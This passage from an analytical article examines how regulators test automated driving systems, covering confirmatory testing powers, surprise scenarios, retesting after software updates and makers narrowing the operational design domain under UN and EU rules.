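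The Alliance also objects to regulating the maker's procedures, which it says "does not establish a safety performance floor". This is a good argument against relying on audits alone. But the Alliance also opposes absolute requirements, and without some requirement that holds in every admissible scenario there is no minimum either. It prefers measurable criteria for particular scenarios and a general standard of no unreasonable risk. The criteria could set a minimum for the scenarios they cover, but the general standard would leave the other scenarios to judgement.

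The definition of a road user affects which tests are fair. In May 2026, UN experts discussed a proposal to include animals in the definition, and some asked whether vehicles would then have to respond to insects. The experts noted that the draft already described animal behaviour in as much detail as pedestrian and cyclist behaviour, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

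China's national rules build on the draft GTR but have additional and more detailed provisions, its representative said at the January meeting where UN experts approved the draft. China's mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, GlobalAutoRegs reports. It covers systems that need a person ready to take over and systems that don't. Where detailed provisions specify test scenarios, laboratories can compare their results more easily, but makers also learn more about what to prepare for.

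The UN regulations' drafters also plan at least two rounds of amendments, GlobalAutoRegs reports, and a new UN task force on exchanging scenario information is due to first meet on 17 December 2026. The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, calls the regulations a beginning "rather than the definitive validation of this technology" in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026).

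### Scenarios the maker left out

In April 2026 the engineering standards body SAE proposed two explanations of what an assessor may do. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the one dated 25 April describes confirmatory testing as a check on whether the maker's testing is "accurate"; the earlier wording was "trustworthy". It makes an exception for road tests that nobody can replicate exactly.

An assessor who only checks whether a maker's reports are accurate can miss situations the maker never considered. Suppose a maker honestly reports passing 500 scenarios but never thought of a school bus that stays still for several minutes. An assessor who repeats 50 of the 500 will find the reports accurate but won't test how the system handles the bus.

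SAE's proposals therefore also let the assessor ask for more testing. The other proposal, dated 27 April, lets the assessor identify scenarios missing from the maker's evidence and request additional tests under agreed protocols. The assessor may also vary the maker's scenarios by changing the starting conditions, the range of a parameter or the assumed environment. According to GlobalAutoRegs, these variations may lie inside the ODD, at its edge or outside it. They should be reasonable and suit the available test tools, and the assessor must be able to judge the results against either the maker's earlier results or the system's expected behaviour.

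The European Commission proposed similar wording on 30 April. The assessor would choose confirmatory scenarios by considering the system's description, its ODD and the claims in the safety case. These tests could also be within the ODD, at its boundary or outside it, and could be simulated, GlobalAutoRegs reports.

Makers have reasons to resist these powers. The Alliance complained that the January draft set no benchmark for "sufficient" validation and risked "an open-ended testing obligation". It also doubted that outside testers would have the technical capacity to assess a system across the full range of complex situations. An assessor who can always ask for another scenario can delay an approval indefinitely, and competitors whose assessors ask for less gain an advantage.

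A maker's list of scenarios omits whatever the maker forgot, so an assessor limited to that list cannot test those cases. A reasonable compromise is to let the assessor add any scenario within the ODD or at its edges, provided the assessor explains in writing why the situation is foreseeable. The maker could dispute that explanation before an appeals body but could not refuse a test merely because it had not planned for the scenario.

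Both sets of proposals were for a guidance document that explains the UN regulations. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a May 2026 draft described the document as helping to apply the regulations without adding obligations. Even if the final guidance includes the proposed wording, it can only explain powers the regulations already give. Experts revised the document in September and sent it to WP.29 for discussion in November and possible adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

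### Surprise tests and repeatable results

Makers want to know the tests in advance so that they can check their vehicles before applying. Published tests also let another laboratory repeat the work and let buyers see what an approval covers. The argument for secrecy is that makers can tune their software to cases they know.

Much of this conflict disappears if the authority publishes the range and keeps only the exact values secret, as the American "any" rule allows. The authority can draw the values after the maker has handed over the final software, then publish them when testing ends. EU authorities must already record the values so that others can trace and repeat the tests, although the regulation has no general rule on whether to announce them beforehand.

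A surprise *kind* of scenario is harder to justify because the maker can object that nobody could have foreseen it. But it is more valuable for finding gaps, since it tests whether the maker thought of the situation at all. The school bus would be a fair surprise for a robotaxi on American streets, but a helicopter landing in front of the car probably would not be.

Under GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposal from the summer of 2026, when a confirmatory test appears to reveal a failure, the assessor should send the results to the maker, who repeats the test. If the maker gets the same result, it develops a remedy. If not, the two sides discuss the discrepancy and agree on what to do next. Repeating a test is easiest when the same starting conditions always produce the same result.

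Letting the maker repeat a failed test protects it from errors in the assessor's equipment, but could also lead to real, occasional failures being dismissed. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian dummy in one run out of five under identical conditions. If the assessor records a collision and the maker repeats the test once, the maker has an 80% chance of seeing no collision. The maker would need 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A clean repeat should therefore not cancel a valid failure. The maker should have to show what was wrong with the original test, or run enough repeats to measure how often the failure occurs.

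Because assessors can choose the tests, testing also differs between countries. Under Regulation 185, approval in one country can give a maker access to markets in others, so makers have an incentive to apply where the tests are easiest. At the January meeting, Switzerland's representative asked whether the regulation's requirements for competent authorities also applied to authorities that receive an approval from another country. The British representative answered that they applied only to the authority that grants the approval. A receiving country may therefore depend heavily on the skill of another country's assessors, and a review of mutual recognition is listed as later work (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

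### Testing again after a fix or an update

A maker may repair its system only for the cases it failed, so the authority needs new test cases after a repair. But new cases create another problem if the maker can retake the test without limit.

Suppose a car fails in 5% of the admissible combinations and the authority draws 40 new ones for each application. The car has a 13% chance of passing. If the maker changes nothing important and applies five times, the car has a 50% chance of passing at least once. The authority can counter this by keeping a record of earlier failures, requiring an explanation of each cause and drawing a larger sample after every failed attempt.

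Software updates are harder because they continue after approval. The EU regulation requires an identification number for the software relevant to approval, and the record of each incident must show which version was running. Makers must have update procedures that comply with a separate UN regulation, and they must report changes to sensors or to how the sensors are installed to the authority for further assessment. When a maker seeks a new approval to distinguish software versions, the regulation calls for avoiding duplicate tests "where possible".

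The argument against retesting updated software is that it can delay repairs. If a car has a fault that endangers children near school buses, the old software stays on the road while unrelated parking tests are repeated. Most updates also change only part of the program, and makers can quickly rerun thousands of scenarios in simulation.

The case for retesting is that an update can create new faults, as the release behind Waymo's school bus failures did, and rerunning only old scenarios could miss them.

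An authority can allow an urgent repair quickly and still require wider tests soon afterwards. The maker would rerun every scenario known to cause a failure, then test new scenarios near the changed function and a random selection from elsewhere. The random selection has to be large. For example, if an update causes a failure in one scenario in 1,000, 500 random simulated tests have only a 39% chance of exposing it. The UN drafters have left updates for later work, so the new regulations do not yet specify how much retesting is enough.

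Monitoring in service provides another check. EU makers must report serious crashes immediately and show each year that their vehicles perform consistently with the assessment made before sale. A maker that modifies its system because of a newly discovered significant risk must report this within a month and describe any scenario it had not anticipated. The authority can then add that scenario to future approval tests for every maker, but by then some people will already have been exposed to the risk.

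### Raising the minimum by narrowing the ODD

Removing scenarios from the admissible set can raise a vehicle's minimum margin but never lower it, so a maker can improve the minimum without changing how the vehicle drives. Suppose a car has 1.5 metres to spare in its worst dry-weather scenario and 0.4 metres in light rain, but falls 2 metres short in heavy rain. Excluding heavy rain from the ODD raises the minimum from −2 to 0.4 metres. The EU regulation lets the maker set the ODD's limits, and the authority ignores listed tests that fall outside them.

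Leaving difficult conditions out of the ODD can be a good safety measure. A car that handles heavy rain badly should not drive in it, and a maker can start with easy conditions and add harder ones as the system improves. The Alliance argues that makers already have a strong incentive to define the ODD precisely, because a loose definition means more validation work. That incentive does favour precision, but it also favours leaving out difficult conditions. Makers have a commercial reason to include them, since a robotaxi that stops whenever it rains loses customers.

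Excluding a condition helps only if the car can recognise it and stop in time. The EU regulation requires the vehicle to anticipate leaving its ODD and to stop safely when it reaches the limit of that ODD. Unless there is a severe failure, the vehicle should aim to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared. Stopping from 50 km/h at that rate takes about 3.5 seconds and 24 metres, and longer if the car first has to find a safe place. If a downpour starts without warning, the car will drive in excluded conditions for at least a few seconds. A storm could also make an entire fleet stop at once and block streets across a city.

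For the same reason, a maker cannot sensibly exclude other drivers who cut in abruptly. The car cannot identify such a driver until the manoeuvre begins, when it is too late to leave the road. A maker can credibly exclude rain, darkness or a type of road because the car can detect the condition, or get it from a map, before the danger arises.

Makers can fairly object to tests outside the ODD if the assessor expects normal driving there, since a system designed for dry roads isn't meant to drive well in snow. But the assessor can instead require the car to detect the snow and stop without hitting anyone. The proposals to allow confirmatory tests at and beyond the edge of the ODD matter because, without such tests, a maker could claim a high minimum level of performance by excluding conditions that its cars will nevertheless enter.

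A maker may also change the ODD after approval, and the Alliance complained that the draft GTR did not make clear how to handle such changes. If a maker extends a service from dry roads to wet ones, the old result covers only part of the new admissible set, so the maker needs new evidence for the added conditions and for the transition into them. EU makers must also report any operation outside the ODD within a month, which helps the authority check whether the cars stay within the limits that made their test results favourable.
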